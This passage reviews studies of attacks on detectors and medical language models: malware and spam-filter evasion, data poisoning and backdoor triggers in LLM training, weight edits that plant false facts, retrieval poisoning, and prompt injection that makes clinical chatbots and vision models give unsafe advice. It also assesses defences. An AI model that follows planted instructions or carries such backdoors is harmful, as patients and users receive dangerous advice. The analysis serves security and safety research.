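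However, the researchers altered lists of functions rather than programs, so they did not show that any of the resulting malware would run. The attacker also had to know which 160 functions the detector examined, and could get as many verdicts from it as the training required.

### Changing files that have to run

In *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) removed the need to know the detector's features and worked on real Windows files. Their program could make up to ten changes to each file, chosen from a set meant to preserve the file's behaviour. It received a reward of 10 if the file got past the detector and 0 otherwise.

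Such rewards are rare at first. During training on ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, the program made up to 50,000 changes and found only 1,543 variants that evaded the detector. When it succeeded after several changes, the reward did not show which had mattered.

The table shows how often the trained program got new files past the detector, compared with changes chosen at random.

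| Type of malware | Trained program | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed collection | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut (a virus) | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

With at most 200 test files of each type, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Training had added little to the attack. Every change was supposed to leave the malware working, but two of the ten altered files the researchers checked no longer ran properly. Counting broken files as successful attacks makes the success rate too high.

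They then submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with dozens of antivirus engines. For ransomware, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 52.5 to 16.5 out of 65. Random changes reduced the median from 44.5 to 9.5, so the engines were vulnerable to changes in general. Some of the files they didn't flag may no longer have worked.

Better learning methods later gave higher success rates. *MERLIN* (2022), a study of the same kind of attack, reports a 74.2% success rate against a research detector called Ember. Against one commercial antivirus product, changing the learning method raised the rate from 30% to 70%. A low success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker's program was poorly trained.

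Success against one filter also does not reliably predict success against another. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) compared several programs that alter malware. Those trained against Ember lowered its scores well, but most of ten leading antivirus products resisted the altered files well. Some of the other engines on VirusTotal missed them fairly consistently.

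### An email filter that disclosed its scores

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Silent Break Security tried this approach on Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial product that wrote numerical scores into email headers, the technical lines that most users never read. According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the model and use it to write emails that scored better.

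PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces a record from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It describes how researchers trained a neural network on an email filter's scores and used what they learned to get malicious emails past the filter. It gives no success rate.

Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explained that the copied score was an intermediate value and that the product did not use it directly to block spam. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and the vast majority of its customers also used a second engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient.

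Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the problem, but its objections are serious, because a copy of the model becomes less useful as the original changes. The company gave no measurements of how well the two engines together would have stopped the crafted emails. The case shows that researchers could imitate part of a commercial filter from the outside, but it is weak evidence about how many harmful emails would have reached anyone.

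### Language models trained on a filter's responses

More recent attacks train a language model to write the variants itself. *Training Specialist Models* (2025), by the security firm Outflank, describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write malware that could evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a commercial security product. Outflank used reinforcement learning in which automatic checks, rather than human judgements, determine the reward. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, the model's output completely evaded the product about 8% of the time.

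An 8% success rate is low for a single attempt, but an attacker who can test files privately can try many times. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 81%. The 8% figure comes from the developers' own tests, which do not show how long such malware would go unnoticed on a working network.

Ranganath and Ramesh (2026), in *StealthRL*, published a more detailed evaluation of an attack on detectors of AI-written text. They trained a small language model to paraphrase such text, using the scores of two detectors. The reward was roughly:

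(1 − average suspicion score) + 0.1 × similarity in meaning

For example, a paraphrase with a suspicion score of 0.74 and a similarity of 0.95 receives a reward of about 0.36. Another with a suspicion score of 0.36 and a similarity of 0.85 receives about 0.73, so training favours it even though it is further from the original meaning. The actual training also rescaled the suspicion part of the reward.

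The researchers tested the model on 14,656 AI-written texts. Paraphrasing lowered the average AUC of four detectors from 79% to 43%. When each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of human-written texts, the detectors caught an average of only 2.4% of the paraphrases. The two detectors not used in training caught 0.2% and 8.9%. Because the model was already trained, each text needed only one paraphrase and no further queries to any detector.

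Ranganath and Ramesh report an attack success rate of 97.6%, but this includes texts that the detectors would have missed anyway. There were probably many of these, since the detectors' average AUC was only 79% before the attack. One of the detectors had also been trained on the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so the results may be weak evidence about newer detectors.

Attackers can learn well from verdicts alone if they practise on a surrogate, a stand-in for the detector they want to evade. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to alter Android malware by adding code from harmless apps. At each step, the network either makes another change or submits the file to the detector. It learns on a surrogate trained on different data from the target, then applies the same strategy to the target, which returns only "malicious" or "benign".

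McFadden and colleagues' attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors. They gave earlier attacks the same set of permitted changes, so the comparison measured only how well each attack chose among them. The new attack's success rate was 21% to 39% higher than that of the earlier attacks, in relative terms. Reusing the learned strategy on a new target also worked better than reusing files that had fooled the surrogate detector, with a relative gain of 82%.

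These results depend on the assumption that adding code never breaks the malware. Anderson and colleagues made a similar assumption about their Windows files, then found that some no longer ran.

### Defenders who attack their own systems

A defender can run the same loop to find weaknesses and then train the detector on the variants that get through. Anderson and colleagues added their 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data and repeated the attack on new files. The attack's success rate fell from 12% to 8%, or about eight fewer files if all 200 test files counted.

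Even that small improvement may be misleading. The software that altered the files left recognisable marks in them, so the detector could have learned to spot those marks instead of the malware. A real attacker using different software would not leave those marks.

McFadden and colleagues had more success with a version of their attack that could use the detector's internal scores. Training detectors on its output reduced the success rates of both this attack and an older one to below 17%. Detectors trained on the older attack were more than five times as vulnerable to the new one, so the strength of the attack used in training made a large difference. The protection also weakened when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the defender had not used in training.

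*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of language models in security, describes 2024 work in which Fairbanks and Serra used a language model to rewrite phishing emails so that filters missed them. They then recovered accuracy by optimising the instructions given to a defending model.

AI developers call this kind of testing of language models automated red-teaming. One model generates prompts for the model being tested, a grader scores the answers, and training steers the first model towards prompts that produce harmful answers. Like spam and malware filters, safeguards that stop familiar attacks can fail against attacks optimised to defeat them.

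Red-teaming a medical language model requires a grader that can judge clinical harm. As in an attack on a filter, a graded score gives the attacking program more to learn from than a pass-or-fail one. Lee and colleagues measured a 7.8% rate of seriously harmful answers. If a program started from that rate and was rewarded only for such answers, about one attempt in 13 would earn anything. A reward that rose with the severity of harm would also let the program learn from the difference between a harmless answer and a mildly harmful one.

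If dangerous answers are rare, most of the answers the grader flags may be safe, as with the false alarms of image detectors. Training would steer the program towards answers the grader wrongly flags as well as dangerous ones, so clinicians would have to check a sample of what the program found.

### Making filters harder to probe

The simplest countermeasure is to hide the scores. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit software security organisation, recommends this because many attacks rely on detailed output. Proofpoint told customers they could remove the score headers without making the product less effective. But hiding scores only slows attacks. Lowd and Meek, Hu and Tan, and McFadden and colleagues all defeated filters that returned only verdicts.

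Deliberately adding random errors to the verdicts is no better, as Lowd and Meek pointed out, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the answers. If a filter gave the wrong verdict 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, a majority of nine answers would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The errors would also affect every legitimate user.

Query limits can slow an attacker considerably. At 100 test messages a day, the search that needs fewer messages to get past the naive Bayes filter would take 31 days, and the more thorough one 620 days. An attacker with 50 accounts could cut these times to less than a day and about 12 days. OWASP also recommends looking for suspicious series of inputs, which could reveal an attacker who sends thousands of nearly identical messages.

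These measures don't help much if the attacker has the same model or a similar one, as OWASP acknowledges. Someone who installs an antivirus product on their own computer may be able to test files there without the vendor noticing. The transfer results for Android malware suggest that attackers can avoid much of the probing by using a surrogate model, even one trained on different data.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, their attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. Afterwards, the filters blocked about as much as they had without an attack. However, Lowd and Meek do not describe searching again for words that would get past the retrained filters. When Hu and Tan let the attacker respond to retraining, their detector lost all its gains each time. Retraining therefore helps most when the defender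 can update faster than the attacker.

When McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors with newly labelled apps, the detectors regained accuracy they had lost as apps changed over time, but became easier to attack. A modified updating method preserved both accuracy and robustness.

Some checks do not depend on learning. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' methods, recommends email authentication, which tests whether a message comes from the domain it claims. Adding harmless words to a forged email does not change the result. But authentication cannot stop a criminal who uses their own domain, so it has to work alongside other checks. PromptRiskDB records a case in which phishing websites evaded a model that looked for imitations of well-known brands, but other parts of the detection system still identified them.

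## Experiments with corrupted training data and model weights

Attackers can plant text in the data that medical language models learn from, as they can with filters that retrain on new messages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or does medical work. In use, it may also look up reference documents before it answers. An attacker can interfere at each of these stages or change the model's parameters directly.

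| Route | Who could take it | What has to go right | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text in pretraining data | Anyone who can publish on the web | The text reaches the developer's collection and survives filtering | Train again, at great expense |
| Corrupted fine-tuning data | A contractor, hospital employee or company that prepares the examples | Nobody checks the examples closely | Fine-tune a clean copy |
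| Edited parameters | Someone who redistributes an open model or breaks into the computer that stores one | The hospital installs the altered copy | Reinstall the original |
| False reference documents | The author of a web page, or anyone who can add to a hospital's document library | The search program selects the document | Delete the document |

### False articles in the pretraining text

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulated attack on The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used for pretraining. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5% of its documents. The researchers used the language model GPT-3.5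 to write false articles, replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with them, and trained models on the result. These models produced more false information about the targeted topics and more harmful answers on other medical subjects.

The team then reduced the amount of false text. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the study as finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 false articles cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that over 7% of a model's answers were wrong at this level of poisoning.

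The quoted sentence is unclear about whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 7% of the poisoned model's answers were harmful, a relative increase would mean about 3 extra harmful answers per 1,000, while a rise in percentage points would mean 48. A small test would probably miss 3 extra harmful answers per 1,000 but might well detect 48.

Alber and colleagues found that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks routinely used to evaluate medical language models. One likely reason is that a benchmark covers the whole of medicine, while the attack concentrated on a few topics. If 5 of 1,000 exam questions concerned vaccines, a model that got all 5 wrong would lose only half a percentage point. Better prompts and further training on instructions did not repair the models.

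NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, says an attacker could hide a false article in a web page's code, where visitors wouldn't see it, and time it for when programs that collect training data were due to visit. One of the team's examples was an invented study claiming that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthesia. But the team corrupted the dataset directly, so the experiment does not show how many such articles would get through a developer's own collection and filtering.

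### A share of the data or a number of documents

Researchers disagree about how much false text an attacker would need for a larger model. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This estimate keeps the share of false text at 0.001%, so a model trained on 20 times as much text needs 20 times as many false articles.

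*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind such estimates. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio earlier research had recommended, so the larger models learned from far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

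The team measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Fluent text has low perplexity. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

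In other tests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and trained it further so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many the model had been trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The same was true when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public service.

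These results are compatible with those of Alber and colleagues because the two teams taught their models different kinds of behaviour. A secret trigger phrase almost never occurs in clean text, so adding clean text does little to make the model unlearn the response. Accurate articles about vaccines, however, counteract a false claim about them, and a larger collection contains more such articles. The number of poisoned documents may therefore matter most for backdoors, while their share of the training data may still matter for false medical claims. Neither study tested this explanation.

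Earlier, Abtahi and colleagues concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise a medical model, whatever the size of the dataset. The new experiments support this for simple backdoors in language models, but they don't show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot advise against vaccination.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. They also acknowledge that more complex behaviour might require more poisoned documents.

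The models were also trained on less text than many real-world models. The smaller ones were trained on at most 40 tokens per parameter, compared with about 286 for Llama-2-7B (2 trillion tokens for 7 billion parameters). If clean text gradually weakens a backdoor, the same attack could be less effective on a model trained on more of it.

Even if an attack required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker might be able to corrupt that much. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical pretraining collection. That is 270 times the share in the vaccine experiment, although the estimate is an upper limit and Wikipedia's editors would try to remove the changes.

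### Fine-tuning a model to give harmful advice

A company that fine-tunes a model controls all the fine-tuning examples, so it can corrupt far more than 0.001% of them. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, by researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the University of Maryland, tested this kind of attack. The researchers used GPT-4 to summarise 1,200 hospital discharge notes, then generated one normal and one harmful answer to each of three questions about every patient. The harmful answers advised against a COVID-19 vaccine, recommended adding the painkiller ibuprofen to the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or recommended unnecessary scans.

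The team fine-tuned models on data from 1,000 of the patients and tested them on the other 200. For comparison, it also tested a standing prompt containing the harmful instruction. The table shows how often three of the recommendations appeared.

| Model and condition | Vaccine | Ibuprofen with warfarin | MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaltered | 88.1% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o, clean fine-tuning | 99.5% | 0.5% | 45.5% |
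| GPT-4o, poisoned fine-tuning | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o, malicious prompt | 6.5% | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, clean fine-tuning | 100% | 5.5% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned fine-tuning | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B, malicious prompt | 2.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% |

The models invented plausible medical reasons for the harmful advice, which would make the harm harder for a patient to spot. Newer models were no safer than older ones. The malicious prompt had the least effect on the medical model PMC-Llama 13B, which recommended the drug combination for only 11.4% of patients, but the NIH team attributes this to the model's poor ability to follow instructions. After poisoned fine-tuning, the same model recommended the combination for 74.1% of patients.

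The vaccine results are harder to interpret for some models because the unaltered models disagreed widely. GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every patient, while Llama-2 70B recommended it for only 8%, which left an attacker little room to lower that rate.

These attacks had no trigger, so the bad advice appeared for ordinary patients. They also needed a lot of poisoned data. The success rate rose with the share of poisoned examples, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only when that share reached about 75%. Because the training set was always the same size, the experiment can't separate the effect of the share of poisoned examples from the effect of their number.

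The NIH team reports that poisoned fine-tuning hardly affected scores on three medical benchmarks. Most differences were small, but the GPT-4o model trained to recommend the drug combination scored 61.2% on questions about medical research, against 67.7% for its clean counterpart. That gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. A hospital that had only the poisoned model would still learn little from its score, since 61.2% is not suspicious in itself.

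In a smaller study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BioGPT, an open biomedical model, on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They then used poisoned question-and-answer examples to make it insert chosen words into its advice. In one example, it recommended mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during chemotherapy, when the correct answer was the painkiller Tylenol. The altered answers scored about as well as normal ones on standard measures of text quality. Das and colleagues call mesna a trigger word, but it appears in the answer and not in the question, so this example is not a backdoor in the usual sense.

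### Changing one fact inside a model

An attacker with a copy of the model can change the information it gives without training it on new examples. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, did this by altering about 1.1% of a model's weights in a single layer.

Their method treats the layer as a table of associations. A list of numbers, k, represents a subject such as insulin, and multiplying it by the layer's weights, W, gives another list, v, which represents what the model associates with that subject. The attacker chooses a false association, v′, and changes the weights so that k leads to it. In simplified form, the new weights are:

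W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W is (5, 2) and the keys for insulin and aspirin are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their values are 5 and 2. To change insulin's value to −5, the formula changes W to (−5, 2). Aspirin's value is still 2, which shows how an edit can leave unrelated knowledge intact. But a subject with the key (1, 1), which overlaps with both, goes from 7 to −3. The full method also accounts for how keys are distributed, but the edit can still affect related subjects.

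Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false biomedical statements on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Editing a model made the false completion of a sentence much more likely and the true one less likely, even when the sentence was rephrased. In several contexts, one edited model described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. Perplexity on ordinary text did not change, so a general test of language ability would not have revealed the edit.

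The team also edited false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing examination into Llama-3 8B. The model then gave a different answer to 36% of the questions. Some of the changed answers may have been wrong before the edit, so accuracy could have fallen by less than 36 percentage points. In a separate test, the model complied with 2% of requests it was supposed to refuse, and with 58% after the team edited one layer.

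The test material has some weaknesses. GPT-4o helped write the prompts, and a doctor checked only 50 entries, of which 47 fully matched the intended false statement. The team also reports that the misinformation persisted throughout a conversation, as expected, since a conversation does not change a model's weights.

The two studies that compared editing with fine-tuning reached different conclusions. Han and colleagues found that editing planted facts more reliably and disturbed other knowledge less. Das and colleagues found that edited models wrote less coherent answers than those fine-tuned on poisoned examples. The comparisons differed, since Han's team fine-tuned only one layer at a time on the false statements, while Das's team trained on complete answers and judged how well the results read. An attacker who can train on many examples may do better with fine-tuning, while editing suits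 someone who wants to change one fact with little effort. Editing also requires access to the model's weights, which data poisoning does not.

### Triggers in scans and health records

Backdoors in image classifiers work on the same principle as the trigger phrase. Suppose a supplier adds a small white square to the corner of 200 diseased chest X-rays, labels them healthy and mixes them into a training set of 100,000. The model can lower its loss on those 200 images by learning to treat the square as overwhelming evidence of health. If its score for disease is normally the sum of what it finds in the lungs, it can learn to compute:

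score = evidence of disease − 10 × (1 if the square is present, otherwise 0)

On an X-ray without the square, the second term is zero and the score is the same as it would be without the attack, so testing on ordinary images doesn't reveal the backdoor. When the square is present, an X-ray with strong evidence of disease might go from a score of 4 to −6. Real networks don't separate the two terms so neatly, but the example shows why a backdoor need not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

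The attacker needs a trigger that rarely occurs by accident. If it resembles the position markers a hospital puts on its X-rays, those markers could cause unexplained errors that staff would notice. Joe and colleagues used the pattern of missing values in a health record to control a model that predicts death. Gaps are normal because clinicians order different tests for different patients, and the attacker doesn't have to enter false results. With 20 optional tests, there are about a million patterns of present and missing results, and many almost never occur because clinicians tend to order certain tests together.

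Hospitals often replace missing values with an average before a model uses the record, but this doesn't necessarily hide which values were missing. If every missing potassium result becomes exactly 4.1, the model can learn to treat that number as a sign of a missing result.

### Hospitals that train a model together

Federated learning lets hospitals train a shared model without sharing patient data. A central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patient data and returns only the changes to the parameters, which the server averages to update the model. The records stay at the hospitals, which protects privacy but prevents the server from inspecting them for poisoned examples.

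Plain averaging gives each participant a lot of power if the server accepts changes of any size. Suppose nine honest hospitals each propose raising a parameter by 0.10, and a tenth hospital, controlled by an attacker, proposes lowering it by 1.90. The average is −0.10, so the parameter falls even though nine of the ten hospitals proposed raising it. A dishonest technician who only adds bad examples at one hospital has much less influence, because averaging divides the resulting change by ten.

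Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme values. In this example, the median is still 0.10, and so is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest proposals before averaging the rest. The server can also limit the size of each hospital's contribution.

An attacker who knows the rule can adapt by proposing changes that look normal. If honest proposals range from 0.02 to 0.18, the attacker can propose 0.02 every time, which pulls the model slightly in the wrong direction in each round. The rule can also penalise honest hospitals with unusual patients. A children's hospital may propose changes very different from other hospitals', and if the server keeps discarding them, the model will probably serve children less well.

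Robust aggregation also conflicts with some privacy measures. In secure aggregation, the hospitals encrypt their changes to the model so that the server can read only the total. This stops the server from reconstructing patient data from one hospital's changes, but makes it harder to calculate a median or find any hospital whose changes look suspicious.

### False documents that a model looks up

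An attacker can also corrupt the documents a model looks up through retrieval-augmented generation, without changing the model itself. If the search program selects five passages from a library of a million and one of them is false, that passage makes up a fifth of the evidence. In the vaccine experiment, false text made up 0.001% of the training text.

The attacker therefore needs far less text but has to get the system to select it for the right question. A false guideline on warfarin doses, for example, would have no effect on questions about asthma. Deleting the document also ends the attack, unless someone has already copied the answer into a patient's record.

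A retrieved document can carry instructions as well as false facts. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for tools already in use, hidden instructions in retrieved text are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. It recommends checking each document's provenance and isolating retrieved content from the rest of the system. Provenance is easier to check for a hospital's few thousand guidelines than for the whole web, but checking it gives little protection against an employee who is allowed to edit those guidelines.

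Retrieval is also a common proposal for correcting a poisoned model, since trustworthy documents could outweigh the false information it contains. Han and colleagues warn that search results can vary with the wording of a question, that the documents may be outdated, and that a manipulated model could still direct users to incorrect information. Busy clinicians may not check the answer against the source.

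### Filtering data and checking weights

A developer can try to remove poisoned text before training. False alarms matter less here than for scans, because a developer may lose little by discarding 1% of clean web pages, whereas a hospital has to investigate every flagged patient. The filter may not need to catch every poisoned document either. If it removed 150 of 250, it would leave 100, which were too few for the attack to work in the tests by Souly and colleagues. But an attacker who expected the filter to remove the same share could plant 625 documents so that 250 got through.

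Gibberish is also much easier to filter than a well-written false article. Souly and colleagues cite 2025 research in which a model learned to answer specific prompts with responses that never appeared in its training text, so a filter searching for those responses would have found nothing.

A hash can reveal changes made to a model after it was published. Han and colleagues suggest that hospitals compare the hash of their copy with that of the official version, and that developers keep a permanent record of every update. They note that nobody has extensively validated this in large deployments. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the hash, so a mismatch shows only that someone needs to explain the difference. A matching hash doesn't rule out that the original was already poisoned, or that its developer planted one of the undetectable backdoors that are theoretically possible.

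A model's weights may show signs of poisoning. The NIH team found that models fine-tuned on more poisoned data tended to have larger weights in the small matrices added during fine-tuning. However, a hospital would not know what size to expect without a clean version for comparison. Shrinking the weights of a poisoned Llama-3.3 70B model cut the attack success rate for unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72%, but helped less with the tasks most susceptible to attack.

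That result needs replication. The team says its formula shrinks large weights more than small ones, but the printed formula shrinks large positive weights the least. It changes each weight near zero by at most 1.6%, which seems very little to cause such a drop.

### Checking the answers

Another defence is to reword the user's question before the model receives it, in case the attack depends on particular wording. When the NIH team tried this on poisoned models, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 43% for the GPT-4o models but by only 17% for Llama-3.3. The team then added reworded questions to the poisoned training data, after which rewording reduced the success rate by only 10% for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama. Many of the image defences also failed against the first attacker who took them into account.

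A second language model did even worse at checking the answers. When the NIH team asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so GPT-4 probably accepted almost every malicious answer as clean.

Alber and colleagues had more success with a check based on a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the established relationships between them. A program finds the medical terms in an answer, identifies the stated relationships between them and looks for those relationships in the graph. It would flag the statement that insulin treats low blood sugar if the graph contained no such link. According to NYU Langone, the check works in near real time on consumer hardware and with any language model.

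In the team's tests, it caught 91.9% of harmful content. The F1 score, which combines this rate with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 85.7%:

F1 = 2 × (share caught × share of alarms genuine) / (share caught + share of alarms genuine)

The missing value works out to about 80%, so roughly one alarm in five was false. That share depends on how common harmful content was in the test. If half the material was harmful, the program must have flagged about 23% of the harmless half. With the same error rates in a chatbot where only 1% of the material was harmful, about 4% of alarms would be genuine.

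The check is harder to evade through optimisation than a trained detector because its last step compares claims with fixed entries in the graph. But it can only check the kinds of claims the graph covers. If the graph records only which drugs treat which diseases, the check may miss a wrong dose or an omitted warning. It may also flag a new treatment that has not yet been added.

The graph also has to be trustworthy. Developers often build such graphs from published papers. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could corrupt them with text written by a language model. A graph that experts maintain by hand would be harder to corrupt this way, but slower to include new findings.

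## Experiments with hidden instructions to clinical language models

In prompt injection, the attacker adds text to what a language model reads while it works on a case, and leaves the training data and weights unchanged.

### One stream for instructions and data

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a hospital program looks up a patient, it can send the database the search command and the patient's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. A language model has no separate input for data, so the software around it joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the patient's record into one sequence of tokens. The model computes each word of its answer from the whole sequence.

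The software usually adds markers to show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the standing prompt priority. But the model learns this priority only from examples, so it can fail on text unlike those examples. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users try to get around a model's safeguards, for example by presenting a request as role-play.

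If the system prompt has 300 tokens, the question 20 and the patient's record 5,000, a planted instruction of 15 tokens makes up less than 0.3% of the input. It can still change the answer more than pages of test results do, because developers fine-tune models to follow requests.

Medical records make the distinction harder because they contain many legitimate instructions. In a discharge letter, a hospital doctor may ask the family doctor to repeat a blood test or stop a drug before surgery. A model that summarises the letter should report these requests without acting on them. A filter that deleted every sentence phrased as an order would remove part of the patient's care plan.

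Outside text can arrive in letters from other hospitals, retrieved web pages and messages that patients send through an online portal. Images can contain text too, and scans often show a name, a scale or the machine's settings, so a few extra words may not look out of place. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that hospitals receive many scans from outside practices, sometimes on unprotected discs. Instructions can also be in a file's metadata or in characters that a person cannot see.

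### Rewriting the patient's question

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, by a Korean team (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), simulated an attacker who alters a patient's message on its way to the model. The team wrote 12 six-turn scenarios. The patient described a complaint and later asked for treatment, the model made its main recommendation at turn 4, and the conversation continued with a question about safety and follow-up advice. In the attacked conversations, a program added the attacker's text to the patient's request at turn 3.

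In some scenarios, the added text used the patient's details to promote red ginseng or the opioid oxycodone. In the most dangerous ones, it cited invented research or guidelines in favour of a harmful drug. The team ran each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it, as a control, on each of three small commercial models, for a total of 216 conversations.

An attack counted as successful if the model made the unsafe recommendation at turn 4. This happened in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). The 94.4% figure covers all the attacked conversations, though Scimex's press summary, *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts*, applies it only to moderate- and high-risk cases.

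| Model | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Overall, the unsafe advice persisted to turn 6 in 75 of 108 conversations (69.4%), though the attack may not explain all of this. In the opioid scenarios, 18 of 36 attacked conversations still contained the recommendation at turn 6, but 10 of 36 controls also contained mildly inappropriate advice by then.

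The overall success rate combines very different degrees of harm. Ginseng recommendations account for 45 of the 102 successes, although the rate would still be 90% without them. At the other extreme, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended thalidomide, which can cause severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman in all six of their attempts, while Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times. The paper gives success rates of 91.7% for extremely harmful advice and 93.3% for highly harmful advice, but its list of scenarios and refusals suggests that the two figures are swapped.

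In October 2025, the team tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, using a refined attack that altered the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. In the fifth, Claude took up the planted content at first but then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide in the controls. Five runs per model give only a rough estimate of how often the attack succeeds. Even for five successes in five runs, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 48%.

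Lee, Jun and colleagues argue that outsiders can carry out prompt injection without privileged access, but the attacker in their study needed malicious code in the patient's browser, for example in a compromised extension. Code that can rewrite outgoing messages can often also rewrite the reply on the screen, and an attacker who can do both would not need to fool the model.

Someone who can only plant text in a document has a harder task, because the hospital's software has to select the document and the model has to follow an instruction that is not part of the user's message. In the MPIB benchmark described earlier, instructions planted in documents succeeded only about half the time, even when the documents were placed directly in the model's input. The two studies used different models and definitions of success, so the gap between their results is only suggestive.

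### Instructions hidden in scans

Clusmann and colleagues tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. There were three for each type of image: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopic images of the gut, and microscope images of tissue. The models had to describe each image using a fixed template. The attack was a short instruction to report the organ as healthy, placed in the written prompt, in the image itself or in another image shown just before it.

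| Model | Lesions missed without attack | Lesions missed with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

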